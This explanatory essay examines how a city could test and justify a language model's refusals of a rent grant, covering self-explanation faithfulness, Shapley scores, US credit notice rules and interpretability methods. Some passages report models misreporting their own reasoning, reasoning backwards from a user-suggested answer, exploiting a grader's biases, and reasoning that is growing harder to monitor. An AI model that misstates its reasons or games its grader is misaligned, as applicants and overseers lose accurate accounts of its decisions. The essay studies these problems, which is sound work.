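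Some of the remaining error comes from models deciding inconsistently, which no explanation could make perfectly predictable. For Qwen 3 32B, the highest achievable gain was about 78%, and its explanations reached 36%. The researchers also found little sign of hidden discrimination in the income task. Misleading explanations were no more common when a person's race, sex or age changed, but they were more common when education or occupation did. This suggests that models mostly had trouble describing how they used complicated factors. These results are more encouraging than the nurse example, but they come from newer models and from questions not designed to provoke bias.

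The gains might arise because any sensible explanation helps an observer. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7%, roughly nine-tenths as much, with another model's. Self-explanations therefore do seem to contain some information that another model's explanations lack, but not much. Similarly, in the job-applicant experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, outsiders' guesses nearly matched the participants' own reports.

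### What an average means for one refusal

A gain of 33% is an average across all the refusal letters, so it doesn't show how faithful any one letter is or what share of them are correct. In the example, the number of errors fell by 20 overall. The explanations may have corrected 20 predictions and spoiled none, or corrected 35 and spoiled 15. An applicant can't tell from the average whether their own letter corrected a prediction or spoiled one.

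In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one such case, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it followed "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who relied on this clear and reasonable principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

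The gain also depends on which features vary between the cases. If the city tested its model on pairs that differ in income, arrears and household size, letters about arrears might score well. Spelling would never vary within a pair, so the test couldn't reveal that the letters omit it. Such a test measures how well explanations describe the factors the testers thought of.

The average gain also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Mayne and colleagues call the gain an average-case measure that may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The average is useful evidence for a city choosing between two suppliers, but only weak background evidence for a court deciding whether one applicant got the real reason. The court would learn far more by rerunning that applicant's file.

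### Judging explanations by their use

Given these difficulties, Herrewijnen and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that researchers should also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act effectively. In their view, a self-explanation can put a technical analysis into plain language, give a human decision-maker arguments to consider, or contribute several viewpoints to a discussion.

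The proposal makes most sense when a person still has to decide. If the model writes that a photographed reminder may not prove a debt, the clerk can look at the photograph and judge the argument regardless of where it came from, just as they could judge a point in a colleague's memo regardless of the colleague's motives. But the clerk needs the time and willingness to disagree. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

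The model's explanation is supposed to report the ground for refusing the grant, but an explanation can be useful and still misreport that ground. Suppose the letter advises the applicant to send a bank statement. The applicant sends one and gets the grant because the stronger document outweighs the spelling. The letter helped this applicant, but it hid the unlawful influence of spelling, which will affect the next applicant.

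Herrewijnen and colleagues largely accept this objection. They call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also consider self-explanations insufficient on their own in fully automated, high-stakes decisions. A supplier would therefore be misusing their paper by citing it to defend fluent but untested refusal letters.

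### Training models to report on themselves

Developers usually train models to give good answers, not to describe how they reach them, so better training might improve self-explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models directly on simulatability. A model reasons about a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and an observer uses that reasoning to predict how the model would answer without the cue. The training rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence openly. The model must also avoid attributing its answer to a cue that had no effect.

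The training raised the observer's score for detecting the influence of cues by 35 points out of 100. This score combines how well the observer finds real influence and how well it avoids reporting influence where there is none. The observer's accuracy improved by only 2 points on more general changes to the question, such as asking about a different substance. The improvement also did not carry over to cues against an answer rather than for one.

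For the rent grant, bad spelling seems to work against approval, which makes it more like the cues where training didn't help. Nobody would have included it in the training unless they already suspected that it affected decisions. The training also doesn't stop a model from following a cue. At best, the refusal letter would include spelling as a reason, and the applicant could then challenge it.

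In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model to describe what the original model's internal features respond to, what happens when someone alters its internal states, and whether removing a certain part of the input would change its answer. They got the correct answers for training from experiments on the original model.

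Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 at describing its own internal features, while Qwen 3 8B scored 70 at describing those features. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 74 at best, so Llama 3.1 8B's access to its own internals made up for its much smaller size. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77, which suggests that a closely related model can explain a model as well as it can explain itself. The trained copies can also repeat any errors in the experiments they learned from.

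The city could train such a copy to predict whether the decision would change if the applicant's spelling were correct. For a single application, correcting the spelling and running the model again would be simpler and more reliable. A trained copy would be more useful for suggesting which of many possible changes to try first.

### How close the experiments come to benefit decisions

None of these experiments used applications for a public benefit. The closest task is probably the income task in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where a model reads facts about a person's job, education and working hours and gives a yes-or-no answer. Hase and Potts included exam questions on law, but these test legal knowledge and do not involve an applicant's documents. The experiments also did not use the newest models. Gains and disclosure rates differed even between models from the same developer, so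 the city would have to test the version it uses.

A benefit decision also differs from these tasks because the rules are public. In the income task, the explanation may be the observer's only clue to the model's criteria. An observer who knows the rent rules might correctly predict 190 of 200 decisions without any explanation. If the letters then corrected 3 of the 10 errors, the gain would be 30%, close to the best published results but based on only three cases. Most letters would add nothing because they would only repeat a rule the observer already knows.

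The city would learn more from cases that the rules don't settle, such as the photographed reminder. Hase and Potts used a similar approach for their more general questions, keeping only those where the model's answer differed from the observer's own. For the rent grant, the city would collect files where the model's decision surprises an experienced clerk, then check whether the model's letters would have let the clerk predict it.

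## Scores for each input and statements of what would change the result

The city can also explain a refusal without asking the model for its reasons. It can run the model on many altered versions of a file and calculate how much each part of the file contributed to the result. These scores are called a feature attribution, and a feature is any part of the file that gets a score, such as the income or a passage of the covering letter. The city can instead look for a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the file would have changed the decision, for example "You would have received the grant if you had sent a bank statement." Both methods use the model's decisions on altered files, so they avoid the main weakness of self-explanations. But even a correctly calculated score doesn't show what would happen if the applicant changed that feature.

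### How Shapley values divide up a refusal

The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to a decision, an analyst picks a baseline, meaning a reference file, and puts the applicant's details into it one at a time. A detail's score is the average change in the output when it goes in, taken over every possible order. With n features, the score of feature i is:

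score(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S are added before i.

Suppose a second applicant for the rent grant earns 1,700 euros a month, over the limit of 1,500, and sends no proof of arrears. Either defect alone means refusal. The baseline is a file the city would approve, with an income of 1,300 euros and complete documents. A refusal counts as 1 and a grant as 0. In half of the orders, the applicant's income replaces the baseline income before the documents change, which turns a grant into a refusal, a change of 1. In the other half, the missing documents have already caused a refusal,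 so the income changes nothing. The income's effect therefore averages 0.5, and so does that of the documents.

The refusal is overdetermined, which means that the missing documents and the income were each enough to cause it. If the applicant sent the documents, the city would refuse again because of the income, and a lower income wouldn't help without the documents. An applicant who reads only these scores might still expect to gain something by sending the documents.

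Now suppose the city refused only applicants with both defects. Whichever defect is added first changes nothing, and the second causes the refusal, so each again scores 0.5. But correcting either one is now enough to secure the grant.

| Rule | Shapley score of each defect | Sufficient for refusal? | Necessary for refusal? | Result of correcting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either defect means refusal | 0.5 | Yes | No | Still refused |
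| Only both together mean refusal | 0.5 | No | Yes | Granted |

A defect is sufficient if it leads to refusal whatever the rest of the file contains, and necessary if the city would have approved the file without it. Applicants who want to know what to fix need to know which defects were necessary, but the Shapley score is the same in both rows. The first applicant, with the photographed reminder and the spelling mistakes, belongs in the second row if either a bank statement or correct spelling alone would have secured the grant.

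A simpler method, leave-one-out, does measure necessity by removing one feature, keeping the others and recording how much the output changes. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes this as a form of counterfactual reasoning that is too limited. The second applicant's case shows one limitation, because both defects score zero even though they caused the refusal.

Scores also depend on the baseline. Suppose the analyst compares the second applicant with all past applicants, of whom 20% earned too much and 40% lacked documents, independently of each other. The city refused 52% of them, which leaves 48 percentage points to explain, so each defect scores 0.24. If the baseline were a single file that the city refused for excess income, both defects would score zero. All of these scores are correct, but they measure the same refusal against different baselines.

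### When the input is a letter

The features of an application form are its fields, and those of a covering letter are its tokens or passages. Ten passages form 1,024 possible sets, few enough for a computer to test them all, but 300 words form about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most methods therefore estimate the scores from a random sample of sets or group the text into larger pieces. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) cites examples of both, and calculates scores for language models that classify financial cases from structured data.

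It is also unclear what it means to remove a word. Without "not", the sentence "I could not pay the rent in March" describes a tenant with no arrears, so the score for "not" partly reflects the model's response to a different story. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deletion can also shift the input away from ordinary text, and that many implementations substitute a baseline token instead. But the choice of substitute also affects the scores.

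Spelling is especially hard to score this way. If the applicant wrote "arears", deleting the word removes both the mistake and the information. The effect of eleven spelling mistakes would be spread over eleven words, each of which might score low. An analyst could measure the effect of spelling as a whole by comparing the model's results for the letter and a corrected copy, but would first have to suspect that spelling matters.

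*llmSHAP* points out that some mathematical guarantees of Shapley values can fail because language models usually draw their answers at random. The city could largely avoid the problem by scoring the probability that the model writes "Refused".

### Why methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). For a model that sorted news sentences by topic, they looked at the 11 words each method scored highest, about a quarter of a typical sentence. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of these words. The methods agreed more on data with a few named fields. The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often met such disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled the disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such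 as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle it.

The text model was an older and much smaller kind of network than today's language models, so the figures may not carry over. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also argues that many reported disagreements are unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. Disagreement is informative only if the methods share, among other things, a baseline and a way of altering the input. This defends the methods, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives a list of "the main factors" without being told which quantity the city calculated. If the city is free to choose the method, it can also choose which result to report, and so meet an explanation rule only on paper.

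The ranking can change even if the method stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use the same inputs differently. Low income and rent arrears often occur together, so a supplier's update could reverse their order in the ranking without changing the model's accuracy.

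### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a stronger result about what anyone can infer from the scores. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly lower income would make approval more or less likely. Under certain conditions, no test based only on the scores can guarantee a better answer than random guessing. If a test is guaranteed to recognise one of the two patterns 80% of the time, its guarantee for the other can be no higher than 20%. The theorem has three conditions:

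- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linear means that if the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get by itself. SHAP, the most popular version of Shapley values, has both properties, and so does a method called Integrated Gradients.
- The feature varies continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the question concerns.
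- The possible models are varied enough to combine either pattern within that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks normally are.

The theorem concerns a guarantee that must hold for every such model, so it doesn't imply that the scores always mislead. For a purely linear model, they give the right answer. The researchers expect the proof to extend to inputs that take separate values, as long as there are more than a few values. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no features, such as whether a document is present, but the scores can mislead there too, since the two rent rules have identical scores and opposite consequences.

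The failures also occur in models that were not contrived to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on five datasets of named fields, including credit approvals, and three of images, but none of text. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. Simpler methods that examine only small changes sometimes did much better on the named fields, but no method did well on images.

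Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly to test the change in question. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to any of ten features more than 90% of the time without false alarms. This assumes that the output changes smoothly with the input, which may not be true of a model that reacts to a single comma. But the rent applicant has one specific question, and answering it by repeatedly running the original and corrected letters takes far fewer queries.

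### Principal reasons in US credit notices

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders in the United States that refuse credit to give applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them they have a right to those reasons. It doesn't apply to a city's rent grant, but it is a useful example because the federal agency responsible for it, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), publishes an official commentary that explains how to select reasons.

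According to CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any principal factor, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. A lender whose scoring system relied heavily on spelling would have to give spelling as a reason. Under the regulation, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender also can't just cite its internal standards or a failing score.

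The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short. According to the commentary, there is no fixed number of reasons, but giving more than four is unlikely to help.

It also lets the lender choose the baseline. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed or among all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is acceptable. For a scorecard that adds up points, each shortfall equals the factor's Shapley value with the sign reversed.

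The two comparisons can give different main reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence. People who just passed average 35 and 18, so the applicant falls short of them by 15 and 8, and income comes first. All applicants average 22 and 17, so the applicant falls short of that average by 2 and 7, and length of residence comes first. A notice that lists four reasons could include both, but if there were ten factors, the choice of comparison could determine which four the applicant learned about.

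These passages are unchanged in CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended effective 21 July 2026. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the two final rules of 2026 and mentions no change to the notices. One rule removed liability for practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent, and the other reduced the data that lenders must collect on business loans. However, CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that in May 2025 the agency withdrew a 2022 circular on notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to do so when the system is a neural network.

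The commentary is hard to apply to a language model that reads letters. A credit system that lacks the required statistical validation counts as "judgmental", and the reasons must then relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but there is no such person if a model decides alone. The general requirement of accuracy would presumably still apply, but the commentary's methods for choosing reasons are designed for a system with a list of scored factors.

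### Accurate reasons that lead nowhere

An accurate reason can still leave the applicant without a route to approval. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above $100,000 and owns a suitable home, and either fact bars admission. The model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the home would still disqualify it.

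Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would get the same request approved. When several independent reasons bar approval, the explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from each. For the second rent applicant, it must cite both the income and the documents.

The study tested 20 language models on 420 refusals under seven sets of rules, including three for US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid). Software applied the rules, so the correct reasons were known exactly, and the models only wrote the explanations. In six of the seven sets, when a refusal had at least two independent reasons, citing only one correct reason almost never gave the applicant a way to get approved.

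Checking whether the cited reasons were true did little to identify useless explanations when there were several reasons for refusal. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.49 across all models in those cases, compared with 0.93 for small models when there was only one reason. Language models acting as judges scored at most 0.62 when asked whether the reasons were correct, but the best judge scored 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

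When a refusal had several reasons, the strongest models gave a valid route to approval in 92% to 99% of cases, and the smallest in 23% to 70%. The share fell as the number of reasons grew, and the strongest models averaged 84% when there were four or more. Asking for every applicable rule raised the share by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 openly available models that had started below 90%. Asking what the person should change didn't help the three small models that Arunkumar V tested this way. They usually proposed a concrete change, but following it led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time.

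The cases were invented combinations of facts, so these figures don't show how often real applicants receive useless reasons. The study also tested explanations of written rules, which are easier to check than a language model's own decisions. But it shows a weakness in the advice to list about four reasons. If five independent defects each bar approval, an applicant who corrects only the four in the notice is refused again. Some applicants cannot get approval because a reason for refusal is something they can't change, such as citizenship, and an honest letter would have to include that fact.

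Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the decision rules themselves. A city that followed the Finnish approach could do this for the income limit, since software applies it, but not for a language model's assessment of a photographed reminder, because no written rule determines that assessment.

### Showing that a decision was wrong

Applicants may also want to show that the refusal was a mistake, which takes different evidence from learning how to get approved. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested in Dun & Bradstreet that a counterfactual explanation could help people understand and contest a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that such an explanation rarely gives people enough to have the decision reversed.

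Three researchers in Munich and Tübingen examine what follows when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Suppose the city refuses an applicant, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved an almost identical file. If both files deserve the same treatment, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. The researchers prove similar results for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the system's behaviour around a case, and Anchors, which looks for a set of facts that nearly always fixes the decision there. Each method can reveal an error near the applicant's file, but the decision on the file itself may still be right. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding one nearby is weak evidence that this decision is wrong. The researchers discuss a version of Shapley values only in a footnote and consider it weaker still, because it relies on the model's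 output for files far from the applicant's.

They propose three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards:

- **Equally good models disagree.** If 100 models, trained by the same procedure and on the same data, are equally well supported and 30 of them would approve the applicant, the probability that the refusal is wrong is at least about 30%. This assumes that the facts in the file are correct and that the model in use was effectively a random choice from the group.
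- **A fact in the file is wrong**, and the model approves the application once somebody corrects it.
- **The model ignored evidence** that would outweigh its conclusion, such as a landlord's sworn statement that the city's form had no place for.

The first kind would be hard to obtain for the rent grant because the city can't retrain a commercial language model 100 times, and comparing models from different suppliers would not meet the proof's conditions. The other two kinds are more practical, and applicants can often supply the evidence themselves.

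Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision only by whether its outcome matches the truth, or at least what the available facts support. Courts also ask whether an irrelevant matter influenced the decision. If only the corrected letter succeeds in repeated runs, the results could therefore support a challenge in England, even though they don't prove that the applicant deserves the grant.

It then matters who chooses the counterfactual. The city could truthfully tell the first applicant about the bank statement and leave out the spelling, which is the applicant's best ground for a challenge. Testing every statement by running the model is safer than asking the model to predict its own behaviour, but it doesn't prevent this omission.

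Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, suggests letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to query the model with alternative inputs. The rent applicant could then submit a corrected letter and see the result. But few people would think to try this, and those with poor spelling may be the least able to correct their letters. An advice centre that handles many refusals would be more likely to notice the pattern.

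### Screening the whole system

The case for using attribution is stronger when the city examines thousands of decisions at once. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends a version of Shapley values for language models that read financial text. It finds that the scores satisfy conditions drawn from financial expertise, and recommends them for managing model risk, for instance by comparing how much the same feature matters in different models.

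The city could split 1,000 old applications into ten passages each and score every passage, which would take about a million runs, or far fewer with sampling. If the covering letter often pushed the result towards refusal, staff could read the letters with the highest scores, notice the spelling mistakes, and rerun those files with corrected copies. A misleading score would waste some staff time and a few runs, whereas in a refusal letter it could lead an applicant to look for the wrong document.

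The city shouldn't take a low score as proof that a feature doesn't matter, because a feature can score zero and still change the result. It also can't count on errors cancelling out over many files. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for one very simple family of models, the sign of the score is wrong more than a quarter of the time on average. Screening by score can suggest what to test, but the city would also need to directly test features that should be irrelevant, such as spelling, whatever their scores.

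## What the model's internal workings can prove

Rerunning an application with the spelling corrected can show that the spelling changed the result, but not how. How it did so may matter legally, because a refusal looks worse if the mistakes led the model to treat the applicant as a foreigner than if they only made the letter harder to read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study such questions by reading or altering a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Their methods produce mechanistic evidence, which is evidence about the internal computation behind an output. Some methods only show that the model contains a piece of information, while others test whether it uses that information or propose a path from the input to the answer.

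### From presence to cause

A probe, the tool that Cox and colleagues used to look for early answers, supports the weakest claim. Suppose the city's experts train a probe on 2,000 letters, half of them badly spelled, and it recognises badly spelled letters from the model's activations 98% of the time. This shows that the activations contain information about spelling, which is to be expected because the model has to process "arears" differently from "arrears". It doesn't show that the information affected any decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue what activations contain, and warns that researchers still need to consider carefully what follows from such findings. The probe by Han, Kim and Jeon that identified the next name but not the final answer shows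 why this care is needed.

Probes also find only what they were trained to find, whereas learned features are meant to reveal concepts that nobody looked for. A single neuron, one of the model's basic computing units, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent the activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

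A feature's label can misdescribe what the feature responds to. One feature was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was also active in astronomical tables and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped the model predict the year 1995 (36 + 1959). A feature that the city's experts labelled "spelling mistakes" might respond to dialect, or to errors from a poor scan.

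Researchers also dispute whether they need learned features at all. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons are predictable and easy to describe. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If that is right, analysts could study the model directly and avoid the second network's errors. For now, two competent experts could describe the same refusal differently, one in terms of neurons and the other in terms of learned features.

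Researchers can test whether a feature affects a model's answers by altering the model's activations. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Pushing the activations against a single feature linked to refusals raised it to 93%. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, but a court would need this kind of evidence, which identifies an internal cause of the change that the added sentence produced.

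The city's experts could do the same with the original letter. Suppose the model refuses it 90% of the time without intervention, 25% of the time when they suppress the spelling features, and 88% of the time when they change its internal activity equally strongly in a random direction. The spelling features then very probably contributed to the refusals. But strong interventions can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku name a synonym instead of an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activity.

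### Tracing a path through the model

An intervention tests one suspected cause. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for proposing the whole path from a prompt to a particular output token. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which learned features take over part of the original's computation. The paper's largest replacement for a small test model had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of test cases, excluding the easiest tokens. To study one prompt, researchers add correction terms that make the two models' outputs match exactly. Nobody can interpret these terms, but their size indicates how much the explanation leaves out.

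The researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later one:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

If a "misspelled word" feature has an activity of 4 and connects to a "doubtful claim" feature with a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input. Adding up all such contributions gives the later feature's total input. An attribution graph is a diagram that shows features as points and these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the weakest parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and causes a 20% drop in the share of behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so the researchers group related features by hand to make the diagram readable.

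Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly produced "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested this hypothesis by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model produced other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it produced "Sacramento".

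The addition example matters most for explanation rules because the model described a different method from the one researchers traced. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one path estimates a sum near 92, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers repeated the trace on this longer conversation and found the same internal paths, with no sign of the schoolbook method.

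Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through a separate process, so the two need not agree. The same could easily happen with the rent grant, because the training text surely contains many refusal letters that cite missing documents. In the addition example, the false explanation did no harm because both methods give 95. A false explanation of a refusal is more serious because the rule it cites might not have led to a refusal.

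The method can also distinguish chains of thought that reflect the model's actual computation from those that don't. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph indicated that it really computed the root of 64. In another problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't calculate that cosine directly, and the user had suggested a final answer of 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning ended at those instead. A chain of thought written to reach a supervisor's preferred refusal might look just as orderly.

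These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their method also doesn't explain attention, the part of the computation that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. A trace of the rent refusal could therefore show that information from the covering letter affected the verdict, but not why the model relied on the letter more than on the landlord's reminder.

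### Several mechanisms for the same behaviour

Even a trace that passes its tests may not be the only correct one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics that means the data allow only one answer. It found four ways in which they are not:

- Different circuits, meaning different parts of the same network, can each reproduce its behaviour without error.
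- One circuit can have several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms can match the network's internal computation perfectly when researchers alter its states.
- One algorithm can match several different places in the network equally well.

Suppose two experts trace how the spelling mistakes led the model to refuse the rent application. One finds that the path runs through "careless applicant", and the other finds that it runs through "unreliable document". If both accounts predict every test result, the tests give a court no reason to prefer either. The court could still accept that the spelling contributed, since both accounts include that. A claim about the exact route, for example that the model treated the applicant as a foreigner, needs much more support.

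Several mechanisms can also operate at once, as Lindsey and colleagues found on almost every prompt. They studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the influence towards that answer came from paths that didn't involve the features for the grader's biases, yet suppressing those features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". Spelling could similarly contribute little to a refusal and still decide it, so an expert who reports only the strongest path could miss the one that matters to the applicant.

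### Asking the activations for an account

Some researchers test whether models can report their internal states. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes an October 2025 study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, as evidence that they can. In these tests, researchers add the activation pattern of a concept to the model's activations and ask the model what it notices. If the model names the concept, that is better evidence than a plausible answer to an ordinary question, because the researchers know what they added. But models succeed only occasionally, and an artificially added concept may be easier to report than ordinary processing, such as the way a model adds numbers or the slight influence of a few spelling mistakes.

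*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates a model's activations into text instead of relying on the model's own account. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

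The researchers used this method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The word "vodka" was one possible cue, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The descriptions led them to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. The case is close to the rent grant because it shows that a model can infer a person's origin from slight cues and act on the inference without mentioning it.

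These descriptions can themselves be made up. They contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce it. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. An analyst can check a claim about the applicant's letter by reading the letter, but can't check a claim about what the model inferred from it this way. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as leads to confirm by other methods. In one such test, they edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and fed the change back into the model, and the rhyme changed only about half the time.

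The field is now investing more in practical tools like these. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

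Anthropic made this change partly because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A city that upgrades its model may therefore learn less from the chain of thought and need evidence from the model's internal workings more. But two leading teams are turning away from complete explanations, so a rule requiring one would probably be impossible to satisfy for years.

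### Internal evidence and the three legal demands

Mechanistic evidence bears most directly on authenticity, the requirement that the stated reasons be the real ones. If suppressing the model's spelling features turns most refusals into grants, a letter that mentions only the arrears is at best incomplete. The evidence could also help the city. If suppressing the spelling features changes nothing, but suppressing the features for a missing document reverses the refusal, the evidence supports a letter that gives the missing document as the reason.

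Evidence from a model's internal workings doesn't show whether the cause of a decision is a lawful ground, so someone has to compare that cause with the statute. For example, the same spelling features might drive refusals of a rent grant and refusals of a licence for court translators. Spelling is irrelevant to the first decision and arguably central to the second, but an expert who examined only the activations couldn't tell the two apart.

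An attribution graph with hundreds of points would also fail to meet the demand for sufficient reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union has rejected a complex formula as an explanation, and such a graph is harder to read than most formulas. A simplified diagram would be easier to read, but the experts who draw it decide which features to group and what to leave out, so a judge would have to trust their summary. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes systems that let specialists in a field question a model and get explanations in their own terms, without knowing how it works internally. A benefits lawyer could use such a system, but so far it is a research agenda.

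Most evidence about the model's internal workings will come after a decision is challenged, when somebody pays for the analysis. Under the English rule in Ermakov, the city could probably use that evidence only to confirm the reason it originally gave.

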